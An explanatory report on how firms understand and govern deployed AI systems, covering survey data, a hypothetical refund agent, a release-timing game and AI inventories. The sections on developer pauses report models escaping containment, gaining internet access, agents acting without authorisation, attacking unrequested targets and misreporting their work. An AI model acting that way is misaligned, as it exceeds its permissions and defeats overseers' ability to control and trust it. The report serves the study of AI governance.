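# How firms understand and govern the AI systems they deploy

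## What it means for a firm to understand and govern an AI system

Firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, write software, sort documents and support decisions. Governing AI inside a firm means deciding where these systems may run, what they may do, who is responsible for them and how someone can correct or stop them. Those decisions depend on how well the firm understands the systems, and its understanding is usually partial. The programs at the centre of these systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by engineers, so a firm has to discover much of that behaviour by testing the systems and watching them in use.

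### Developers, deployers, systems and agents

A *model* is a program that learns from data. Many of the models businesses now use are language models, which take in text and produce text. A *developer* is a firm that trains or substantially builds a model. A *deployer* is a firm that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. A firm can be both, as when a developer's engineers write code with the firm's own model.

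An *AI system* consists of a model, its instructions, data, tools and permissions, and the people around it. Two firms can rent the same model and run very different systems. For example, one firm might have a clerk check every draft reply, while the other sends replies straight to customers. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, rather than only producing text for a person to read. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a search of order records or a payment instruction.

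A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 40,000 customer-service conversations a month. It buys access to a model trained by a developer, but its own staff wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the order records and allowed it to issue refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, compares the date with the returns policy, issues the refund and writes a reply. The retailer is the deployer and is responsible for what the agent does. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, takes this view in its guidance on customer-facing agents. Using an outside supplier does not transfer this responsibility, according to the summary of the guidance in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

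The permission to issue refunds makes this a fairly bold deployment, at least by the standards of UK finance, because it lets an agent move money, even if a refund on a kettle is a smaller matter than a bank transfer. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, surveyed firms about agents in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support human decisions. Agents could act within predefined rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. Only 16% used agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9% let agents start payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, or expected to in the coming year.

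### Three things a firm may not know

A firm may not know how the model's internal calculations turn an input into an output. A large language model performs those calculations with billions of learned numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of the process. The developer can study the numbers, but a deployer that rents access over the internet usually cannot see them.

*Behavioural knowledge* is knowing what a system does, how often and under which conditions, without necessarily knowing how its internals produce that behaviour. The retailer has some if it can say, for instance, that the agent quotes the wrong returns period in about one conversation in 200, mostly when an order includes sale items. Firms gain this knowledge through *evaluation*, a planned test of a system's behaviour, normally before release or wider use, and through *monitoring*, the observation of its behaviour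 in actual use with a way to intervene.

A firm may also not know how it uses its own system: where it runs, what permissions it has, and who depends on it. This knowledge is easy to lose. Suppose the retailer's warehouse team has started to plan its restocking from the agent's refund log without telling anyone in customer service. A seemingly harmless change to how the agent records refunds would then leave the warehouse with the wrong stock. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary published on Mondaq, advises financial firms to map their use of AI, including exposure through service providers that depend on AI tools, because a firm cannot judge which controls are proportionate without that map.

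### How much firms report knowing

The Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), on 26 October 2026, with responses from 196 firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that some 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, against 24% for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Legal 500 applies the 81% figure only to third-party systems that firms rated highly material, meaning those with the greatest potential impact on the business or its customers.

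Firms increasingly buy the kind of system they report knowing least about. In 2026, third parties supplied 53% of high-materiality (most consequential) systems, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of all reported systems, up from 33%. But the 53% describes a few large institutions better than it describes a typical firm. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the high-materiality systems in the survey, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

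The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gives a baseline from 118 firms. Among those using AI or planning to use it within three years, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used and 34% a complete one. The Bank and the FCA attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of third-party models. A third of all use cases came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022.

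The two editions don't show whether understanding rose or fell, because in 2024 firms rated their understanding of all their AI together, whereas the 2026 figures separate in-house systems from bought-in ones, and the mix of respondents also changed. Participation in 2026 was voluntary, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while the survey was open, so firms with little to show may have stayed away. In both editions, firms assessed themselves. Both editions do show that the gap in understanding is in systems that somebody else built.

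Lewis Silkin describes the 77% and the 24% as shares of firms with "deep technical understanding", which is closest to knowledge of how a system works inside. The percentages do not distinguish firms that lack this understanding but have excellent behavioural knowledge from firms that have neither.

### When behavioural knowledge is enough

Doctors have long used treatments without fully understanding how they work. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although pharmacologists have not settled how it acts on the brain. Trials established what the drug does, and for which patients. Because the harmful dose is close to the useful one, doctors test patients' blood regularly and lower the dose or stop the treatment when the readings rise. They also know who is taking the drug and what else those patients take. Doctors rely on this knowledge of the drug's behaviour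 and use in place of an account of its mechanism.

Many people in finance want to treat AI the same way. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was untenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex models, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Regulated firms have an interest in dropping a requirement they find hard to meet, but the FCA partly agrees with them in its *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and testing schemes. It accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), and it criticises firms that explain how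 a model works without showing that customers get good outcomes.

This is probably good enough for the retailer, because its agent does the same few things thousands of times, a person can check whether each refund was right, and most mistakes cost the price of a kettle. If any of these conditions didn't hold, there would be less reason to think it was good enough.

Rare but serious failures are the clearest difficulty. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no wrongful refunds. Even if the tests closely resemble real traffic, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*). At 40,000 conversations a month, that would mean 120 wrongful refunds. A retailer can absorb that, but a hospital could not accept the same uncertainty about fatal doses. It would need either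 far more testing or another reason for confidence, such as a separate check on every dose.

Knowledge of how a system behaves also becomes outdated when people react to the system. Customers who discover that a certain sentence produces a refund will use it again and tell others, so last month's failure rate may badly understate next month's. A rate across thousands of cases also does not explain any single decision, and a person turned down by a lender wants that explanation. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA's examples of good practice include controls to ensure that firms can explain decisions.

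A firm also has to know what its AI system is being used for. If the retailer's personnel department starts using the same model to rank job applicants, a year of good results on refunds provides almost no evidence of whether the rankings are fair.

### Knowledge, authority and means

A firm needs more than knowledge of a system to control it. *Organisational capacity* is the knowledge, authority and practical means a firm has to predict, direct and stop an AI system it runs. The retailer can fail if it lacks any one of the three.

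Suppose the agent refunds any customer who claims that a parcel never arrived, without checking the courier's records. The head of customer service has the authority to withdraw the agent's refund permission and could do so in a minute. She does nothing because nobody tested that kind of claim, and the losses go unnoticed among ordinary returns until the quarterly accounts. The FCA found a milder gap in knowledge at some firms, which assumed that AI outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them. National Law Review describes another firm that used AI to reword its responses to complaints. Before deployment, the firm tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

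Staff can see that an AI system is failing and still not know who has the authority to stop it. A supervisor on the Saturday shift sees an agent issuing refunds by mistake and knows how to turn it off, but not whether she is allowed to. IT and customer service each think the other is responsible for the agent, so the refunds continue until Monday. Some firms in the FCA's review had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and when risks emerged, their staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision.

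Walker and Fallon Smith, a non-executive director and the founder of an AI company, argue that someone senior should be responsible for a system's performance from end to end, with the authority to shut it down, and that when several people share accountability, nobody is accountable. The claim about shared accountability is too strong as a general rule, since firms share some duties without disaster, but it fits the decision to stop a system, where a delay while colleagues confer does direct harm. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework, yet most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

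In the remaining case everyone sees the fault and the head of customer service orders the agent off. By then the retailer has let most of its call-centre staff go, and the agent is handling 40,000 conversations a month, or about 1,300 a day. The software has no way to turn off refunds alone, and switching off the whole agent would leave customers with nobody to write to, so it stays on. What the retailer needs to be able to switch it off would include permissions that staff can withdraw one at a time, and people or an older system ready to take over. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects financial firms to maintain such fallback options. The AI Consortium is a forum in which the Bank of England and the FCA meet industry. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members suggested predefined circuit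 breakers for some higher-risk uses, which would halt a system when it crosses a set limit.

Firms seem to find it easier to write rules than to keep checking their systems. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring and around half reported periodic reviews.

### When capability outpaces understanding

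The comparison with lithium is imperfect because an AI system can change in a day, and earlier experience with it may then no longer apply. Lithium is the same element in every tablet, so experience with it accumulates over decades.

The retailer's failure rates describe one model with one set of instructions, tools and permissions. When the developer replaces the model, those rates apply only to the old system. The new model may be better on average but worse at some narrow task, or wrong about sale items in a way that staff have not learned to look for. The retailer still has its test questions, its records of past mistakes and its staff's sense of where errors tend to start, but it cannot tell how many of the old results still hold until someone reruns the tests.

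New tools can make a firm's knowledge of its AI system out of date even when the model stays the same. Suppose the agent occasionally accepts a stranger's claim to be the account holder. As long as refunds go back to the original payment card, the stranger gains little. If the retailer then lets the agent change delivery addresses, a thief can use the same weakness to redirect a television. The agent makes this mistake no more often than before, but the retailer's estimate of the resulting losses is now wrong.

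A developer can supply a more capable model or a new tool overnight, but a deployer needs time to learn how it behaves through tests and use. A fault that occurs once in 20,000 conversations will appear about twice a month at the retailer. If the developer replaces the model every quarter, the retailer will have seen perhaps six examples, too few to establish much of a pattern, before it has to start counting again with the new model. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. According to The Paypers, the poor practice that the FCA described in October 2026 included firms failing to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

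## Pressures to deploy early and pressures to hold back

Many firms deploy AI systems they know too little about instead of testing them further. They usually do so for ordinary business reasons: a rival has released something similar, investors expect growth, or a software supplier has already switched the system on. The main pressure to hold back is the fear of an incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts outside its permitted scope, or nearly does either.

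### What pushes developers

Developers compete for customers who can switch models fairly easily. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat the most powerful Fable model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If Anthropic spent an extra month testing a competing model, its customers could leave in the meantime.

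Developers also need investors. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Before the sale, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The warning shows that a listed developer has to justify safety delays to people who want a return. It doesn't show how large the effect is, because lawyers include even unlikely risks in such documents.

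Developers also face a less visible pressure to deploy new models internally, because they use their newest models to help build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A developer that withholds a new model from its own engineers during testing therefore slows its research, even if no customer is waiting for the model.

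Reputation can push a developer towards caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, an effect he calls a "race to the top". Amodei is describing his own firm, but the effect is plausible where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer. Staff can also damage a developer's reputation by leaving. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, his post drew over 164 million views, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026).

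Limited computing capacity can also hold a developer back. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computers.

### What pushes deployers

The retailer with the refund agent faces some of the same competition. If another shop answers complaints at midnight, the retailer's customers may start to expect that too. But much of the pressure on a deployer comes from its managers, staff and suppliers.

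Suppose the retailer's board tells every department to use AI and asks for a monthly count of the conversations the agent handles. The head of customer service can raise that count by giving the agent more kinds of complaint. If she instead spends the month testing how it handles complaints about missing parcels, the count stays flat and she has to explain why. Unless the board also asks about wrongful refunds, she has an incentive under its mandate to widen the agent's use but none to learn how it behaves.

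A firm's leaders can also give more people access to AI than anyone can monitor. Anthropic (2026) advertises an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes its Claude models available to all of KPMG's more than 276,000 employees. Having access does not oblige employees to use the models, but no central team could examine every use that so many people might find for them.

Staff also adopt AI tools without being asked, a practice known as shadow AI. An employee who pastes a supplier's contract into a free chatbot saves an hour. If the contract leaks, the firm suffers most of the harm, so she has less reason to be careful than the firm would like.

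Suppliers can take the decision to deploy AI away from the deployer. Suppose a routine update adds an AI assistant to a retailer's accounting software and switches it on by default. The supplier wants many users quickly because usage helps it justify a higher price. The retailer has now deployed an AI system that nobody there chose or tested, and staff can't switch it off until they notice it.

Written policies alone don't seem to contain these pressures. More than half of enterprises report an uncontrolled spread of agents even after adopting the AI risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, according to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026). Forrester sells advice to such firms, so it has some interest in finding them unprepared.

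### A two-firm game

A simple model shows why two firms might both release too early even though each would earn more if both waited. Suppose they have built similar systems and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release now or test first. If both wait, each earns 6 units of profit. A firm that releases alone takes most of the market and earns 8, leaving 2 for the other. If both release now, they split the market with poorly tested products and earn 4 each.

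| Your firm | The rival | Your payoff | Your payoff if releasing carries an expected incident cost of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waits | waits | 6 | 6 |
| releases | waits | 8 | 5 |
| waits | releases | 2 | 2 |
| releases | releases | 4 | 1 |

Without an incident cost, your firm earns 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting if the rival waits. If the rival releases, your firm earns 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Releasing is better by 2 in both cases, so your firm should release no matter what it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by waiting. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Persuading both managers that testing is valuable doesn't solve it, because they already agree that they would be better off if both tested.

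Suppose that a release carries a 10% chance of an incident that would cost the firm 30. This reduces the expected payoff from releasing by 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the rival waits, your firm now earns 5 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If the rival releases, it earns 1 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Waiting is now better whatever the rival does, so neither firm has to trust the other. Any expected cost above 2 would have the same effect, because a firm gains only 2 by releasing before that cost is counted.

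### What the game leaves out

In the game, both firms know the correct cost of an incident, which real firms have to guess. A firm that puts the chance of an incident at 5% expects to lose 1.5, less than the 2 it gains, so it releases. If its rival believes the chance is 10%, the rival waits and earns 2. The more optimistic firm gets the market, whether or not its optimism is justified.

Much of the harm may also fall on outsiders. If customers and bystanders bear half the cost of each incident, a firm again counts only 1.5. Both firms release and earn 2.5 each, while outsiders lose 3 in total. Courts can shift some of that cost back to a firm by holding it liable for harm it carelessly causes. Amodei argues that new AI laws should leave this liability in place, though he doesn't think it is enough alone, and thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

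Real firms also compete more than once. Suppose there is no incident cost, the game repeats with no known last round, and each firm waits until the other releases, then releases in every round afterwards. A firm that releases first gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, those later losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*). They outweigh the gain when *d* is more than one half, so two fairly patient firms could keep waiting. But each would have to see what the other was doing, and a training run, or a model that only the developer's own engineers use, is harder to see than a public release.

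The model also leaves out the people who would benefit from an early release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Firms also have more than two options, since they can release a system to a few customers or withhold its riskier functions.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes wording that required Anthropic to pause training if its models became too capable for those safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer commits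 Anthropic to pausing regardless of what competitors do.

In the game without incident costs, such a pledge hurts the firm that makes it. If a firm promises to wait whatever happens, its rival can choose between payoffs of 6 and 8, and it takes 8. The pledge makes commercial sense only if it changes what others do. Anthropic had hoped the pledge would encourage rivals to adopt similar policies and give governments clear moments at which to act.

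Part of that hope came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic also implemented one demanding set of safeguards on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost.

Anthropic gives three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second reason is a political climate hostile to regulation. The third is that one company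 alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards at the higher levels. Anthropic cites a finding by RAND, a research institute, that the strongest of its security standards is "currently not possible".

These reasons fit the game fairly well. Ambiguous tests leave firms disagreeing about the cost of an incident, and without government action a careful firm cannot count on its rivals to be careful too. But they are reasons for the revision as a whole, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 without mentioning that it had dropped the pledge to pause.

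Anthropic has replaced the old structure with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and now relies on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. The objection has force, because a published goal is much easier to miss than a rule that stops a training run is to break. But the old rules were also weaker than they looked, because Anthropic could rewrite them when they became inconvenient.

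### OpenAI pauses alone

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models while its rivals were free to carry on, which the game without incident costs rules out. It paused the training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

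In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 followed nearly two months later.

The most likely explanation is that the incidents changed OpenAI's estimate of how much the next one would harm the company. It had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and after that, a few weeks without training may well have seemed less harmful than another escape. The shelved release is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up profit for safety, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

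OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November, says that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues that without shared standards a developer that slows down cannot know whether the others are doing the same. OpenAI published no figure for that disadvantage. Amodei has been a little more specific about Anthropic's earlier delay of its Mythos model, from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

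### The call to slow down together

By September, the heads of both companies were looking for a way to slow down without falling behind. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult.

Amodei argued publicly for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried about AI speeding up its own development, and about a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but he didn't propose halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei also called for common standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries, and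 then for coordination with authoritarian governments.

In repeated-game terms, the evaluators would let each developer see whether the others were waiting, and common limits would let them wait together. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed the call but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a model can speed up research without being publicly released. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, according to ETV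 Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both reactions frame AI as a race between countries, much like the race between firms in the game.

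On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a further proposal. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds among themselves and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't explain who would check or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. Unless that is settled, each developer would still have the incentive to release first.

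Both were still proposals at the start of December, but Anthropic had taken some steps alone. It had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

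Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and it is far below what Amodei wants the law to require. The game would predict roughly this gap for a firm that wants everyone to wait but fears waiting alone. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody outside the company can check that it was moved. The blog also notes that Anthropic released several new models between September and early November.

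Embedded evaluators could eventually settle such doubts. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October. But thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show whether shareholders welcomed the delay.

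### How far deployers hold back

Deployers have mostly responded to the risk of incidents by limiting what their agents may do. A 2026 report by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research, an advisory firm, drew on 500 large firms. Business Standard reports that almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 16% had deployed agents across the enterprise. 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% thought their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents. The pattern is similar in UK finance, where 2% of firms gave agents broad autonomy.

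Fear of incidents only partly explains why firms hold back. Forrester found that three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, while only a small minority had them in meaningful production. It ranks uncertain financial returns as the top reason, ahead of gaps in governance. Firms also have to log every action an agent takes so that they can defend it to an auditor, which Forrester judges too expensive at present. Among security decision-makers, 49% named agents as a concern. A firm that keeps an agent on simple tasks may be cautious, or it may not have found a more ambitious use that is profitable. Infosys sells the services that firms would need to go further, so it has a reason to describe caution as a problem they can fix by spending money.

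Waiting also carries risks, as an example from ordinary software shows. The maintainers of Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, corrected a fault in its source code in February 2026 but didn't issue a new version at the time. Nobody then knew that attackers could use the fault to run their own code on other people's computers, and firms kept running the faulty version for months. OpenAI discovered the danger while testing its defences during the September pause.

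For most deployers the cost of delay is less dramatic. Suppose the retailer's agent saves £2 on each of its 40,000 monthly conversations. A month of extra testing then costs £80,000 in lost savings. If the testing prevented 120 wrongful £30 refunds a month, saving £3,600, it would take nearly two years to pay for itself. The retailer would need a stronger reason to delay, such as a chance that the agent will reveal customers' addresses to strangers.

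A firm has less reason to deploy a new model early when it already has one that works. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering firm QBurst, told Business Standard that most enterprises should use cheaper, less capable models for now because they can't yet justify the most powerful ones. If the retailer's current agent already handles refunds well, the retailer probably loses very little by waiting a few months to adopt the newest model.

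The retailer can also avoid much of the cost of delay by limiting the agent's permissions. It could let the agent answer questions and look up orders while a clerk approves each refund. If refunds make up a tenth of the conversations, and the retailer saves nothing on those until testing ends, the month of delay costs £8,000 instead of £80,000.

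## Listing the AI in use and deciding who answers for it

A firm can limit what an AI system does only if it knows the system is running. Staff, managers and suppliers can all bring in AI, so no single department is likely to know about all of it. The firm therefore needs an inventory of every use of AI in its work. Staff then record the details of each use, rank the uses by the harm they could do, and decide who may approve, refuse, expand or stop each one.

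### Finding the uses

Purchase records are the easiest place to start. The retailer's finance team can search invoices and company-card payments for AI suppliers. This will find the contract for the refund agent and perhaps a few subscriptions that individual managers bought. It will miss free chatbots and AI features added to software the retailer already had.

Network logs list the websites that office computers contact, so IT staff can search those logs for known AI services. Identity logs record who signed in to what. If an employee used her work account to join an outside service, these logs may also list the access she granted it, such as permission to read her email. Neither kind of log covers a personal phone on a mobile connection.

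To find AI inside existing software, the person responsible for each product has to check its settings and update notes and ask the supplier what has changed. National Law Review, commenting on a draft US guide to AI and cybersecurity, notes that third-party tools increasingly include AI and so need checking. Such a check would reveal the assistant that a routine update switched on in the retailer's accounting software. The retailer has to repeat the check, since the next update may add another assistant.

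An agent that works in a firm's order system needs an account or a digital key. IT can list the accounts that don't belong to a person and ask who created each one. An agent that uses an employee's login is harder to find, because the logs show its actions as the employee's. If every agent has its own account, IT can tell its actions from an employee's and can switch off that account.

Some uses don't appear in any of these records, and only the staff know about them. The retailer can survey staff about which AI tools they used last month, what they used them for, and what information they entered. It has to promise that nobody will be punished for past use they report, and keep that promise, or staff won't answer the next survey honestly.

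Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many uses both have missed. Suppose the purchase records turn up 30 uses and the survey turns up 40, with 20 on both lists. The survey found 20 of the 30 purchased uses, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all uses, the total is 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60. The two lists together contain 50 different uses, so about 10 are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that the survey finds paid and unpaid tools equally well. Staff are probably more willing to mention a tool the firm paid for, in which case the real total is above 60.

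### Why a ban can drive AI use out of sight

Banning free chatbots because staff paste contracts into them can reduce their use but hide what remains. Suppose 60 people at the retailer's head office use them, and after a ban 40 stop while 20 carry on using their own phones. The ban has done some good by cutting the number of users by two-thirds, but the network logs no longer show the remaining 20. The retailer can't see what they type, choose their privacy settings or close their accounts when they leave the company. If one of them finds that a chatbot invented a clause in a supplier's contract, she can't warn anyone without admitting that she broke the rule.

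This argument rests on incentives, and the size of the effect surely varies by firm. A ban is more likely to work if staff have a permitted way to do the same job. The retailer could provide an approved chatbot, under a contract that stops the supplier from training on the retailer's data, and forbid staff to enter customers' records into anything else. Employees would then lose little by complying, and the retailer would have a log of how they used the chatbot.

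Approval also has to be quick enough that people will ask for it. IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry* reports that 45% of respondents to a survey by Optro knew or suspected that their organisations often deployed agents "without formal approval or review". Optro sells software for managing such risks, and the figure includes people who only suspected it, but a list of only approved uses is probably far from complete.

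### What to record about each use

The inventory needs a separate entry for each use, so one tool may have several entries. If customer service and personnel use the same model, a mistake in customer service may involve only a small sum of money, while a mistake in personnel may lead to someone losing a job. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large US banks, warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

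The retailer's entry for its refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders; refund faulty or missing goods under the returns policy |
| Model version | Rented language model, March version; the retailer's own instructions, version 14 |
| Data | Customers' messages; order records, including names and home addresses; the returns policy |
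| Permissions | Read any order; refund the original payment card, with no upper limit; send replies without review |
| Affected people | Customers in about 40,000 conversations a month; warehouse staff who plan restocking from the refund log |
| Owner | Head of customer service; the shift supervisor when she is away |
| Means of stopping it | IT or the shift supervisor can disable the agent's account; nobody can turn off refunds alone; the remaining staff can answer about 200 of the 1,300 daily conversations |

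Filling in the form has already shown that nobody had set a limit on refunds and that the agent can read any order, although it only needs the current customer's orders. The retailer can fix both problems in an afternoon, before it runs any tests.

The owner should be one person with the power to change the system, and usually not the IT department that installed it. She updates the system's entry in the list whenever its model, instructions, permissions or purpose changes. If the developer won't tell her which version of the model the firm is using, she should write "unknown" and the date she asked.

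The Federal Reserve recommends assessing models together as well as individually, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. If the retailer runs three services on one developer's model, a bad update could disrupt all three. Searching the inventory by model would reveal this risk in advance.

### Ranking the uses

The retailer can't examine 60 uses equally closely, so it has to rank them. It can ask how bad the worst plausible mistake would be (severity), whether anyone could undo it (reversibility), how much the system does before a person checks (autonomy), and how many people or other systems a mistake would affect (reach).

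The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. These questions leave out probability because the retailer doesn't yet know how often an untested system fails. It can judge severity from the system's permissions and data alone, so it can use the ranking to decide what to test first and revise the ranking once it has failure rates.

If a firm scores each factor from 1 to 3 and adds up the scores, the total can hide large differences in severity. Suppose the personnel department uses a model to rank job applicants. The model scores 3 for severity, 3 for being hard to undo, 1 for autonomy because a recruiter decides, and 1 for reach because few people apply, for a total of 8. A system that suggests gift wrap to every customer without review scores 1, 1, 3 and 3, which is also 8, even though seeing an unwanted suggestion is much less serious than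 missing out on a job.

The retailer could instead put a use in the high tier whenever its worst plausible mistake is both serious and hard to undo. A use goes in the middle tier if only one of those is true, or if the system acts on its own and affects many people. All other uses go in the low tier.

| Use | Worst plausible mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Who checks first? | Reach | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
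| Refund agent | A stranger learns a customer's address | No | Nobody | 40,000 conversations a month | High |
| Ranking job applicants | Unfair rejection | Rarely, as applicants seldom learn why | A recruiter | 300 applicants a year | High |
| Invoice assistant in accounting software | Misstated accounts | Yes, before filing | A clerk | All invoices | Middle |
| Drafting product descriptions | A wrong colour or size | Yes | An editor | Website visitors | Low |

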